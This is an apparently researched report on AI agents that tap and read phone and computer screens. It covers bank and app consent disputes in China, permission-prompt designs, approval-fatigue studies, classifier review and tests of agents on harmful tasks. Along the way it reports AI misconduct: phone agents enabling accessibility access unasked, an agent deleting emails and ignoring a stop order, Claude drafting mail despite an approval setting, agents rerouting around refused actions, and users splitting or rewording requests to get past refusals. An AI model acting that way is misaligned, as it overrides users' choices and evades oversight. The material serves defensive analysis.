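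Banks could also lose deposits to agents. In *个人Agent，或将掀起新的存款保卫战*, 郑 notes that large Chinese banks pay 0.05% interest on current accounts, while some money market funds available through Alipay return between 0.90% and 0.97%. Moving 10,000 yuan would earn a customer another 85 to 92 yuan a year. Few people would bother to do this every payday, but an agent could. In 郑's example, a bank with a trillion yuan in current accounts loses 1% of it and must replace that money at a rate one percentage point higher, which costs the bank 100 million yuan a year.

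The commercial motive is real, but it explains Taobao's refusal better than the banks'. The security argument is stronger for banks because they often can't recover a transfer, whereas a shopper can usually return a rice cooker that the agent ordered by mistake. However, the banks' public explanations describe possible harms, and Sacks mentions no theft through the assistant.

### The Nanfang test of six phones

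Agents on other phones could see just as much. The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a think tank affiliated with a Chinese media group, evaluated six smartphones with AI agents and interviewed manufacturers, engineers and legal scholars. According to Sacks' summary, the agents turned on accessibility access without notifying the user. They could then read everything on the screen, including bank card passwords and chat logs, and could tap, long-press and swipe.

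Some of the phones switched the access off once the agent finished its task. Others switched it on to order a car through the ride-hailing app Didi and left it on afterward. Sacks doesn't name the phones or say how many were in each group.

Because the access stays on, it is still active if the user later opens her banking app on the way home, long after the agent has ordered the car. She has no reason to check a setting she never changed. The test also weakens the distinction between accessibility services and INJECT_EVENTS. In principle the user controls accessibility access, but that control means little if the phone's own agent can switch it on without telling her.

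The privacy experts in the study wanted phones to notify users before activating the access and to give them a switch to control it. These are modest requests, much like the permission prompts and session indicators that remote access tools already have. The test shows what the agents could read, but not what their makers collected.

### A second phone, with a right to refuse

The second phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale to the public on 16 September 2026. TechNode's *Nubia NaviX Ultra, the second-generation Doubao Phone, launches from RMB 5,999* (2026) gives the starting price as 5,999 yuan. 虎嗅's *豆包手机，给大家留了30天冷静期* (2026), a critical opinion piece, points out that the assistant still used the INJECT_EVENTS permission.

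ByteDance had changed the procedure instead. Its new Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP) lets an app's developer refuse the agent altogether or limit what it does. According to 虎嗅's *阿宝、小微和豆包* (2026), a legal comparison of Chinese agents, a developer can, for example, close certain pages to the agent or forbid it to take screenshots, publish posts or delete anything.

For the first 30 days, the assistant operated only the phone's built-in apps, ByteDance's own apps and those whose developers had agreed, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026). After that, ByteDance would gradually let the assistant operate apps whose developers hadn't replied, starting with those the company considered less risky. ByteDance promised that the assistant would never operate an app whose developer had refused.

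The 30 days ended on 14 October. FintecDaily counted 155 apps that refused, including those of Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), China Merchants Bank and Alipay. Tencent, which owns WeChat, and its affiliates accounted for 66. Together with Alibaba, Meituan and the video company Kuaishou, they made up almost three quarters of the list. DeepSeek and Kimi, two AI products that compete with Doubao, also refused, which is easier to explain by rivalry than by concern about fraud. Nubia responded that a phone's launch is only a starting point and that the agent would keep improving with use, according to 金融界's *150余款应用拒绝向豆包手机助手开放屏幕自动化操作权限，努比亚称智能体能力会持续进化* (2026).

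This was a better outcome for customers than in December 2025, because a refusal now blocked only the agent, and the phone's owner could still use the app. However, on 24 September, Tencent's game Honor of Kings logged out players on the new phone over an abnormal device environment, and some lost their accounts. ByteDance said the assistant had never interacted with the game. 刘 reports a test by journalists in which the game banned an account for using an outside tool even though the assistant's features were off. If that is right, the game's abuse detection was reacting to the phone itself.

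The main objection to SAEP is that it eventually treats silence as permission. The opinion piece in 虎嗅 compares ByteDance to a neighbour who enters any house whose owner hasn't locked the door. The legal comparison is more favourable, describing SAEP as a flexible opt-out with a deadline and levels of risk. But it also cites Article 140 of China's Civil Code, under which silence counts as agreement only if the law, a contract or the parties' usual practice provides for it. A small bank that overlooked ByteDance's email may therefore not have agreed to SAEP's terms.

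SAEP also depends on ByteDance keeping its promise, because the assistant is still technically able to operate an app that has refused it access. A public list of refusals and a record of the agent's actions make a breach easier to discover but do not prevent it.

### Must the app agree as well as the user?

Chinese lawyers call this "dual authorisation", and many dislike it. *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* (宁, 2026) reports that most speakers at a seminar at Fudan University in Shanghai thought the user's consent should be enough for everyday errands. Zhai Wei, a law professor, argued that an agent is the user's tool and carries out the user's wishes. An American appeals court had recently used similar reasoning when it lifted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an AI company whose shopping agent Amazon wanted to block. The court reasoned that the user was the one visiting Amazon, using Perplexity's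 tool.

The speakers made an exception for payments and other sensitive financial actions, which they thought still needed another safeguard. One of them, the lawyer Chi Cheng, suggested that agents could handle tasks such as booking tickets, but should return control to the user or ask for separate confirmation when money or identity is involved.

The government's guidelines of 8 May 2026 take a similar approach to user authorisation. Three agencies, including the internet regulator, issued them, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Forkast reports that developers must sort an agent's actions into those only the user may decide, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may decide by itself.

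Other official documents cover how agents should identify themselves. 马's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* describes eight national guidance documents that cover identity codes for agents and how they call outside tools. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) reports that in July the national cybersecurity standards committee published a draft guide for comment, which recommends identity checks and access controls for agents' dealings with each other and with outside tools. Simulated taps carry no such identification, but if agents followed these standards, a bank would know when it was dealing with one.

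The financial industry wants the bank's consent as well. By September 2026 it had a standard that bars outside agents on phones from using system permissions to read or operate financial apps unless the institution has authorised them. The opinion piece in 虎嗅 quotes the rule and lists the organisations that helped write it, including ICBC, Alipay's parent company Ant, and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of Doubao's maker, ByteDance.

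By 30 October, a Beijing financial technology alliance and 15 institutions, including five of the country's largest commercial banks, had made the same demand in a joint appeal. 第一财经's *北京金融科技产业联盟联合15家机构发起倡议* (2026) reports that the appeal rules out screen reading and simulated taps without the institution's explicit authorisation, and bars agents from bypassing or weakening an app's existing protections when they take screenshots.

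Neither document is legally binding on all companies, because industry standards of this type are voluntary in China and an appeal doesn't bind anyone who hasn't signed it. But under both, a bank's silence counts as a refusal, whereas SAEP lets ByteDance treat it as permission after the notice period. Refusal is the better default for banks, because a bank that hasn't answered probably hasn't adapted its fraud checks to agents either.

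### WeChat's alternative

WeChat has tried to build consent from both companies and users into its own agent, Xiaowei, which it introduced in June 2026. Xiaowei works with mini-programs, the small apps that other companies run inside WeChat. Each company decides whether to take part and which functions Xiaowei may use, and the user then has to authorise it too. Xiaowei can prepare an order, but the user must enter the password or scan their face to pay. WeChat also chose not to let Xiaowei post or send mass messages on the user's behalf.

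WeChat is extending this approach to outside assistants. According to the legal comparison in 虎嗅, WeChat is working with five major phone makers on an agent-to-agent connection that requires both sides' consent. A phone's assistant would send WeChat a request for one of the functions it offers, instead of opening the app and pressing its buttons.

Suppose a woman asks her phone's assistant to send a friend 500 yuan. An assistant with the INJECT_EVENTS permission opens the payment app, finds the friend, types the amount and, if it works as ByteDance promises, returns control to her for the password. The payment app receives only taps. If the payment company provides an interface for agents, the assistant can instead send a request that gives the friend's name and the amount and identifies the sender as an agent. The company can then set a lower limit for agents, ask more questions about a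 new payee, or show its own confirmation screen. If one assistant starts causing problems, the company can block it without locking out the customer.

| | Accessibility service | INJECT_EVENTS | The app's own interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | The user, though the agents in the Nanfang test turned it on themselves | The phone maker, after which ByteDance asks the user | The app's owner and the user |
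| What the app receives | Taps, plus a list of active services that it can check | Taps that look like the user's | A request that identifies the agent |
| Who decides when the agent must stop for approval | Mainly the agent's developer | Mainly ByteDance | Mainly the app's owner |

Banks have good reason to prefer the last column, since they know their customers' usual payments and often have to deal with the loss. But an interface also gives the app's owner a great deal of commercial power. WeChat could leave out any function that helps people compare prices, or take months to approve a competitor's assistant.

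Alipay's own agent, Abao, reads the screen and simulates taps in mini-programs whose merchants haven't built an interface, but Alipay refuses to let Doubao do the same in Alipay. It can argue that the mini-programs run inside its own app, where it can supervise the agent. Merchants can also opt out, but Alipay, like ByteDance under SAEP, treats those who do nothing as having agreed.

Banks could also gain more control without an interface. The bank manager in FintecDaily's article proposed that a simulated tap on a payment button should automatically trigger a biometric check. This could work on the Doubao phone if ZTE helped, because the phone's software can identify the assistant's taps and could label them for the bank. The check would stop an agent that had misread its instructions or obeyed a hidden one, provided that the customer looked at the payment before approving it. It would do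 less for a deceived user, because a face scan proves only that the customer is present, and a fraudster on a call can ask her to look into the camera just as he can ask her to read out a code.

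## How ChatGPT, Claude and other agents ask before they act

ByteDance promised that its assistant would leave payments to the user, but a bank had to trust the assistant to recognise every payment screen. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft raise the same problem. Depending on the product, the user approves a website, an app, a single action or only an irreversible step. Experiments from 2026 show that people often approve requests they should refuse, so much of the protection depends on how often the agent asks and what the prompt tells them.

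### Approving a site, an app or an action

ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on an OpenAI computer, and the agent operates it while the user does something else. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT asks before it visits a new website. Users can tell it to check addresses itself and ask only if a site seems unsafe. They can also allow every site, which OpenAI advises against.

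OpenAI has designed ChatGPT to ask again in the chat, even on a site the user has already approved, before an action that is hard to reverse or that commits the user to something, such as a booking or a payment. Someone looking for a hotel room might approve the hotel's website at the start and the booking at the end, with no prompts while the agent compares rooms.

On the user's own computer, OpenAI's agents ask for approval by app instead. Codex, its coding agent, needs approval for each app it operates on a Mac, and "Always allow" lets it use that app again without asking. OpenAI merged the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app in July (*ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). Approving a browser can grant far more than approving a calculator, because the agent may gain access to every account the user is signed in to. OpenAI also warns that websites may treat the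 agent's clicks as the user's own.

Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, can ask before every action. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a manual mode in which the user can allow the action once, allow everything on that website, or refuse. An older version of the side panel shows a plan listing the sites Claude intends to use, then lets Claude work within that plan. In automatic mode, now the default in the newer panel, a safety check reviews each action and the user sees far fewer prompts. A third mode skips approvals. The guide says that nothing checks Claude's actions in this mode, but also that Claude always needs explicit permission to enter sensitive information, and it doesn't explain how both can be true.

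Claude needs the user's approval for each desktop app it operates. In Claude Code, approval lasts for one session. A single prompt can cover several apps, with an extra warning for any that have unusually broad access. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, the warning for a terminal, the window where programmers type commands, is "equivalent to shell access". Even after approval, Claude can view a browser through desktop control but can't click in it.

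| Agent | When it asks | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Before a new website, and again before a consequential action | Asks for confirmation |
| Codex on a Mac | Before using a new app, and sometimes before a sensitive action | OpenAI advises users to stay present |
| Claude in Chrome | Before each action in manual mode, or when the safety check needs an answer in automatic mode | Anthropic prohibits them |
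| Claude on the desktop | Before using a new app | Anthropic has trained Claude to avoid transferring funds |
| Fara-1.5 | When it lacks information, or before an irreversible step the user hasn't authorised | Completes them with the user's approval |

### Fara-1.5 and its critical points

Fara-1.5 is a family of small browser agents from Microsoft that anyone can download and run. Its developers wanted it to ask the user rarely, but at the right moments. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, call these moments "critical points" and define them by whether the user has authorised the irreversible step, given all the details of the task, and supplied the personal information the site requires. The answers to these three questions combine into eight cases, each with its own expected behaviour.

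If the user writes only "Please book me a flight", the agent should ask for the missing details, fill in the form and then ask for permission to submit it. If the user supplies everything a contact form needs and adds "Submit it", the agent should fill in and submit the form without asking for permission.

Fara-7B, the previous model, always left the irreversible step to the user. Fara-1.5 can take it after the user agrees. To teach this, Microsoft built imitation websites where an agent could send an email or make a booking without affecting anyone. A stronger model produced sample runs, and an automated checker threw out any run that crossed a critical point without approval. Awadallah and colleagues report that the new models stop at critical points about as often as Fara-7B did.

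The weakness of this design is that users can give permission too early. In one of the eight cases, the user asks for a flight, gives no dates and adds that the agent may submit the purchase. The agent should then collect the missing details and buy the ticket. It is not required to confirm the final price with the user, who may not have expected to pay, say, £900.

Fara-1.5 has learned to recognise critical points, but nothing outside the model forces it to ask before acting. If it fails to recognise a critical point, no prompt appears.

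### Supervision, financial sites and the stop control

OpenAI used to require more supervision. At launch, its earlier product ChatGPT agent needed the user's "active supervision" to send an email and refused to make bank transfers, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT*. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser paused on bank sites and other sensitive sites to make sure the user was watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*.

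OpenAI has discontinued both products. Its *ChatGPT agent* page now sends users to the cloud browser, and Atlas was due to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*. OpenAI's instructions for the cloud browser don't mention a watch mode. Such a mode would fit badly with a browser that keeps working after the user closes the computer.

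The cloud browser keeps ChatGPT agent's confirmations and its takeover, in which the user operates the remote browser directly, but it handles sign-ins differently. Users of ChatGPT agent took over the browser to type a password, and the agent took no screenshots while they did so. The cloud browser instead shows a secure form that passes the password to the website without revealing it to the model. A second model first checks the request for signs of phishing. The user then stays logged in, so a later task can use the account without another sign-in.

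OpenAI at first limited the cloud browser to public sites that didn't require a login or payment. The browser now supports logins, and OpenAI lists payments among the actions that need confirmation, though it warns that some transactions won't work. So OpenAI now relies less on users watching the agent and more on them responding when it asks for confirmation. This approach is probably well suited to payments, since a person watching an agent has perhaps a second to notice a wrong click. It is less suited to privacy, because an agent can read a page of medical results without triggering a confirmation.

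Anthropic is stricter about money. It prohibits Claude in Chrome from making purchases or financial transactions, even if the user permits them. On the desktop, it blocks investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps by default, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*. For banking apps, it only advises users not to give Claude access. It has also trained Claude to avoid transferring funds, but admits that such guardrails "aren't absolute".

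A block on an app is more dependable than training because it holds even if the model follows an injected instruction. But it can still leave gaps. Anthropic notes that when Claude clicks a link in an email app, the link may open in Chrome even if the user never approved Chrome. Claude can't see the Chrome window, but the page still loads. The restrictions also make agents less useful to some people, such as somebody who struggles with a keyboard and may want an agent mainly to pay bills.

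All of these products let the user stop the agent. How well this works depends on whether the control interrupts the program or only sends the model another message. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. In Claude Code, by contrast, the Escape key aborts the action whatever the model is doing.

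The user still has to notice the problem in time. On recent Macs, Claude works in background windows by default so that people can keep using their computers, which makes mistakes easier to miss.

### Michael and Roesner's survey

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined how much say users have over an agent's permissions. They started with 30 research papers and proposals and kept 21 describing systems that let individual users influence those permissions. For each, they recorded how the user states a rule, how the system translates it and what enforces it while the agent runs.

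They then tried five commercial agents in late May and early June: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT agent mode and Codex. They used new accounts, gave the agents access to a test Gmail account or a folder where the product allowed it, and asked for simple jobs such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the jobs under each available setting, then withdrew the access and checked whether the agent still had it.

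The research systems were generally designed for one or two of three goals: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement by ordinary code instead of an AI's judgement. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

The commercial products let users change their minds, but mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and automatic review that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked users to approve every action covered by a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, OpenAI had built in confirmations for high-impact actions, but users could not set their own policy for the remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail there without asking.

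Claude sometimes created a draft email without asking, even when its Gmail permission was set to "Needs approval". In the browser's log, the request was labelled as not requiring approval. When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from the user's instructions, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little harm, but the user had chosen the only setting that was supposed to make Claude ask first. The other choices were "Always allow" and "Blocked".

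In Claude Cowork, users couldn't withdraw a session's permission to delete files in a folder once it was granted, and reopening an old session restored that permission. Codex made automatic review more visible, with a switch that was off by default, but the switch applied to every tool in the session at once.

The test covered two companies and a few tasks, and the products have changed since. ChatGPT's cloud browser now lets people set rules for individual sites, which addresses the complaint about agent mode. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* confirms that the browser asks about each new site by default. Anthropic, by contrast, has made automatic review the default in most of its apps because it concluded that people were no longer reading the prompts.

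### Why frequent prompts lose force

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some requests. However, a programmer may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

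Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary prompt. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop could reflect which testers were still taking part, since those who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Testers' own files weren't at risk, so people may be more careful on their own computers. Fatigue can't fully explain the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

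Yan found more vigilance among people without a software background. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and a second left the decisions to an automatic reviewer. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

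The rules worked worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than requiring approval for every action, and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

There were 140 rules, four per person, so the group had 35 people. Together they faced 245 unwanted actions and stopped 97, or about 40%. This implies rates of about 60% for the group that approved everything and about 54% for the automatic reviewer.

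The people who saw the most prompts did best, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result. The most likely reason is that 18 prompts is a small number. Yan's participants also judged actions with familiar consequences, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot a bad command among lines of code. Yan cautions that the three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of prompts. Together, the two studies suggest that people can handle a few prompts they understand, but that approving every click in a long session gives little protection.

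Outside experiments, people find ways to avoid permission prompts. In a screening survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 agent users said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss the prompts, and only three said they read them carefully. The sample is tiny, but Anthropic's records show a similar pattern. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off.

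Approving an agent's actions automatically can put users' files at risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents affected users' files. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had approved actions automatically. Without automatic approval, users could face hundreds of prompts in one session, so the paper doesn't attribute the practice to laziness.

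An agent maker can reserve prompts for rare and serious moments, as Google did with its 30-second pause before banking apps. It can also prevent users from turning certain prompts off. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, for example, offers an "always allow" setting for websites but not for the user's browsing history. An agent maker can also narrow what "Always Allow" permits. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* limits each such permission to a specific boundary, so a person who clicks without reading grants less access.

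### Letting another model answer

Anthropic uses a classifier to decide most requests. In auto mode, the classifier checks each action before Claude carries it out and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's own environment. Claude then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual prompts. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other apps would follow.

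The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only six that it had allowed, so having a person review every command alongside auto mode would have added almost nothing. The other 110 commands would have got past both.

Anthropic sells the product and chose the dangerous commands, so its figure may overstate how well the classifier works. The 89% also may not hold for emails and payments, since people did slightly better than an automatic reviewer in Yan's comparison. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

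Better evidence for automatic review comes from a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. In Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access, and 5.83% succeeded when automatic review was on. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but that is weaker evidence for the review because only 0.09% succeeded without it.

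Automatic review spares people dozens of decisions, but it also means they see less of what the agent is doing. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Automatic review can help with this, since a person who answers two prompts a day is more likely to read them than one who answers 200.

### Prompts that the operator cannot answer

A permission prompt protects the user only if the agent or person requesting permission can't answer it. Otherwise, an agent that can click anywhere on the screen can also click "Allow". Remote access tools have had the same problem. AnyDesk twice had to fix flaws that let the remote person operate parts of the victim's accept window.

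Claude Code guards against the model approving its own actions by showing approval prompts in the terminal and leaving that window out of the screenshots it sends to the model. Claude therefore never sees the prompts and can't use a screenshot to locate the "Allow" option. Excluding the window also stops terminal text from returning to the model as if it were new information.

As a second protection, Claude Code reserves the Escape key for stopping the agent while Claude controls the screen. On most computers, Escape closes whatever dialog is open, so an injected instruction could tell an agent to press it and dismiss a warning. That attempt should fail because Claude Code "consumes" the key press, meaning that no other program receives it.

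Codex has broader exclusions. OpenAI doesn't let it operate terminals or its own app, because it could use them to get around its security rules. Codex also can't log in as the computer's administrator or approve the operating system's security and privacy prompts. The phones in the Nanfang test had no equivalent barrier, since their agents gave themselves accessibility access.

ChatGPT's cloud browser uses a simpler separation. The agent works in a browser on OpenAI's computer, and the user confirms actions in the chat. A malicious page can display a convincing "Approved" button in that browser, but clicking it shouldn't count as the user's confirmation. Similarly, OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that when a website offers tools to the agent, the site's instructions can't authorise ChatGPT to share information or take sensitive actions.

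These barriers stop the agent from answering a prompt, but the agent may avoid raising one. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, distinguishes instructions, which a model may fail to follow, from permission rules, which the surrounding software enforces. "Ask me before you delete anything" is an instruction, whereas software that intercepts each deletion enforces a rule whatever the model decides. Fara-1.5's pauses are closer to instructions, because the model decides when to ask. Claude's unrequested email draft shows that a setting can look like an enforced rule and still leave room for an AI's judgement.

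*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents can look for another route after a user refuses a prompt. If the user won't let an agent delete a folder, for example, it may try to empty the folder instead. The software has to recognise the second attempt as the same request.

Claude Code's protections work because the program controls what the model sees and which keys it can use. They don't stop a human fraudster who controls the same computer through Quick Assist, sees the whole screen and clicks "Allow" with the victim's mouse. If the prompt went to the victim's phone instead, he would have to persuade her to approve it, so its wording would matter.

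### Naming the payee and the amount

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber £180. One product shows the prompt "Allow the agent to use Chrome?", while another shows "Send £180 to D. Marsh, account ending 4471?"

The agent asks the first question before it has found the invoice, so the user can't yet judge the payment. If she agrees, she permits whatever the agent may do in the browser, including sending £1,800 to the wrong account. The agent asks the second question when it is ready to pay, so she can check the payment against the invoice. She then has a fair chance of catching a misread digit or an injected instruction that has replaced the plumber's account with a thief's.

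An agent could ask for permission to use an app and ask again before making a payment. App permissions limit what the agent can see, which a payment prompt can't do. But permission to use Chrome shouldn't count as consent to a payment.

Many current prompts tend to show a command without explaining its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its incidents partly to such prompts. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, runs whatever code is in that file. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action and give stronger warnings when recovery would be difficult.

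A specific approval prompt is harder to build for an agent that works by clicking. When ChatGPT uses a connected app, it sends a structured request, and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an approval card that names the app and the proposed action. For a payment, software could copy the payee and amount from that request. An agent that controls the screen produces only an instruction to click at a certain position. Usually, a model has to work out from the screenshot that the position is a "Send" button and that the form above it shows £180.

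If the agent making the payment also writes the confirmation prompt, an injected instruction could make it describe the payment falsely, so that the user sees "£180 to D. Marsh" while the form contains another account. A separate model could read the page and write the prompt, though the page might mislead that model too. The safest source is the bank, which receives the actual payee and amount and can show them in its own app before it sends the money.

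Even an accurate approval prompt may leave out the history that makes an action harmful. An agent might be allowed to read a customer list and to send email, but emailing the list would leak it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes approval screens that link a request to the agent's earlier actions and show their combined effect. For a payment, the screen might show that the agent took the account number from an email that arrived this morning, not from last year's invoice.

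A deceived user is the hardest case. If a caller has convinced her that D. Marsh is the bank's fraud department, she'll recognise the name and approve the payment, much as she would tick Quick Assist's box. A specific prompt is still harder for the caller to explain than a request for screen control. He can say "Allow the agent to use Chrome?" is part of a repair, but he has to explain why fixing her computer requires paying a stranger £1,800.

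## What AI companies can detect when a user means harm

Permission prompts can't stop a fraudster who is the agent's own user, so the AI company has to. In tests from 2025, most agents carried out most of the harmful tasks testers gave them. Some newer models refuse far more often, but others still don't. Banned users can return within days. The company has no control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download, once it runs on a user's own computer.

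### Refusals, classifiers and account checks

The first safeguard is training the model to recognise and refuse harmful tasks. Awadallah and colleagues, for example, used publicly available safety datasets and tasks based on Microsoft's policy to train Fara-1.5 to refuse.

A user can try to get around a refusal by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who was building spyware and pages for stealing passwords. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user spread the job over several smaller sessions.

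Classifiers work outside the model, so they can block a request even if the user has persuaded the model to help. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed queries on some topics to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes affected harmless requests. As with Quick Assist's blocks, that percentage doesn't show how many of the interventions were correct.

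Classifiers of this kind suit subjects such as cyberattacks, where the request itself may be a warning sign. Fraud is harder to recognise from its subject, because a message about an unpaid delivery fee could come from a courier or a thief.

The company can also check an account's email address, payment method and internet connection, and compare them with those of accounts it has banned. In one of Anthropic's cases, somebody had created an account with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it. The account logged in through the same proxies (servers that hide a user's location) as a group of banned accounts. It turned out to belong to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers.

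Account signals are less useful when a criminal takes over a genuine customer's access. Anthropic describes an attacker who stole a company's API key, the code that identifies a customer's software to the AI service, and used it for about three weeks. Blocking the key would also have cut off the company's own access.

Finally, the AI company can limit how much each account does in a given period. This slows a fraudster down even if nobody knows what he is doing, but he can open more accounts. The largest operation in Anthropic's report, which aimed to copy Claude's abilities rather than commit fraud, sent nearly 3 million requests a day at its peak from more than 3,500 accounts. That averages fewer than 860 requests per account, which a busy programmer's agent might also send.

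### What a remote access company would miss

Suppose a caller is using Quick Assist to control a victim's laptop and empty her savings account. Microsoft can check the caller's account, device and connection, but it can't see the bank's page. If he directs an AI agent on her laptop instead, the AI company receives his instruction to move the whole balance, along with screenshots of the savings account and the new payee. The AI company therefore has a much better chance than Microsoft of recognising the theft before the money is sent.

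But neither company hears the phone call in which he told her that her savings were in danger. The instruction alone could have come from a customer moving her money to a better account. So even with the screenshots, the AI company may not know about the lie that makes the transfer a fraud.

### Two tests from 2025

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2025) introduced CUAHarm, a test with 104 tasks. Half ask an agent to do damage on a computer, for instance by disabling its firewall or leaking confidential files. The other half are common malicious requests, such as writing fake news.

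The agents worked in an isolated Linux machine, which the researchers restored to a set state for each task. A fixed rule then checked the result. For the firewall task, a command checked whether the firewall was still on. This distinguishes agents that complete a harmful task from those that only agree to it. Each model had one attempt at each task, normally with up to 15 steps, and the researchers used no special wording to get past its training.

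| Model, on the 52 computer tasks | Completed with typed commands | Refused with typed commands | Completed through the screen | Refused through the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 55.8% | 21.2% | 59.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 53.8% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.4% | 1.9% | 88.5% | 0.0% |

Claude 4 Sonnet completed none of the tasks when it had to use the mouse and read the screen, although it refused fewer than half of them. Agents in this setting often opened the wrong application and got stuck there. These failures protect people only until a more capable model is released. Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 40.4% of the tasks through the screen, and its successor's score was more than twice as high.

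The researchers also gave the 52 common malicious requests to the same models running as ordinary chatbots. Claude 4 Sonnet complied with 4% as a chatbot and 21% as an agent. Tian and colleagues conclude that safety training for conversation doesn't fully carry over to agents. However, they instructed the agent to try its best and not give up easily, which may have discouraged some refusals. A few of the computer tasks are also ambiguous. For example, the owner of a machine might have a good reason to ask where its login keys are.

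The researchers then tested whether another AI model could monitor the agents. On average, the monitors caught 77% of the malicious computer tasks. They did better when they could read the agent's reasoning, and better still when they summarised each step before judging the whole session. But the score counts only malicious tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would get 100%. It doesn't measure how often the monitors would wrongly flag an honest user.

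In October 2025, hCaptcha, which sells bot detection to websites, tested five agents on 20 kinds of abuse. hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) lists abuses such as resetting another person's password, testing stolen card numbers and impersonating a customer to a support desk. The testers first asked in plain English. If the agent refused, they reworded the request, and if it refused again, they tried a basic way of disguising it.

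After hCaptcha excluded scenarios that didn't apply, the agents completed 81 of the remaining 89 cases. Only Perplexity's Comet browser kept refusing, which it did in two cases. ChatGPT Atlas complied only after one or more further attempts in five cases, while Claude and an agent called Manus needed no repeated attempts. hCaptcha says that agents usually failed because they lacked a feature, not because they objected to the request.

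The company has an interest in making agents look dangerous, and its report ends by promoting its own product. Its results table is also confusing, because it lists Claude as completing all 18 of its cases but lacking a necessary feature in three of them. Whether some of the scenarios are harmful depends on permission, since a man might reset a friend's password because the friend asked him to. The test still adds to CUAHarm's evidence because it included finished products such as Atlas and Comet. Their makers could have added safeguards beyond the model's training, but any they added evidently stopped very little.

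### Refusals in 2026

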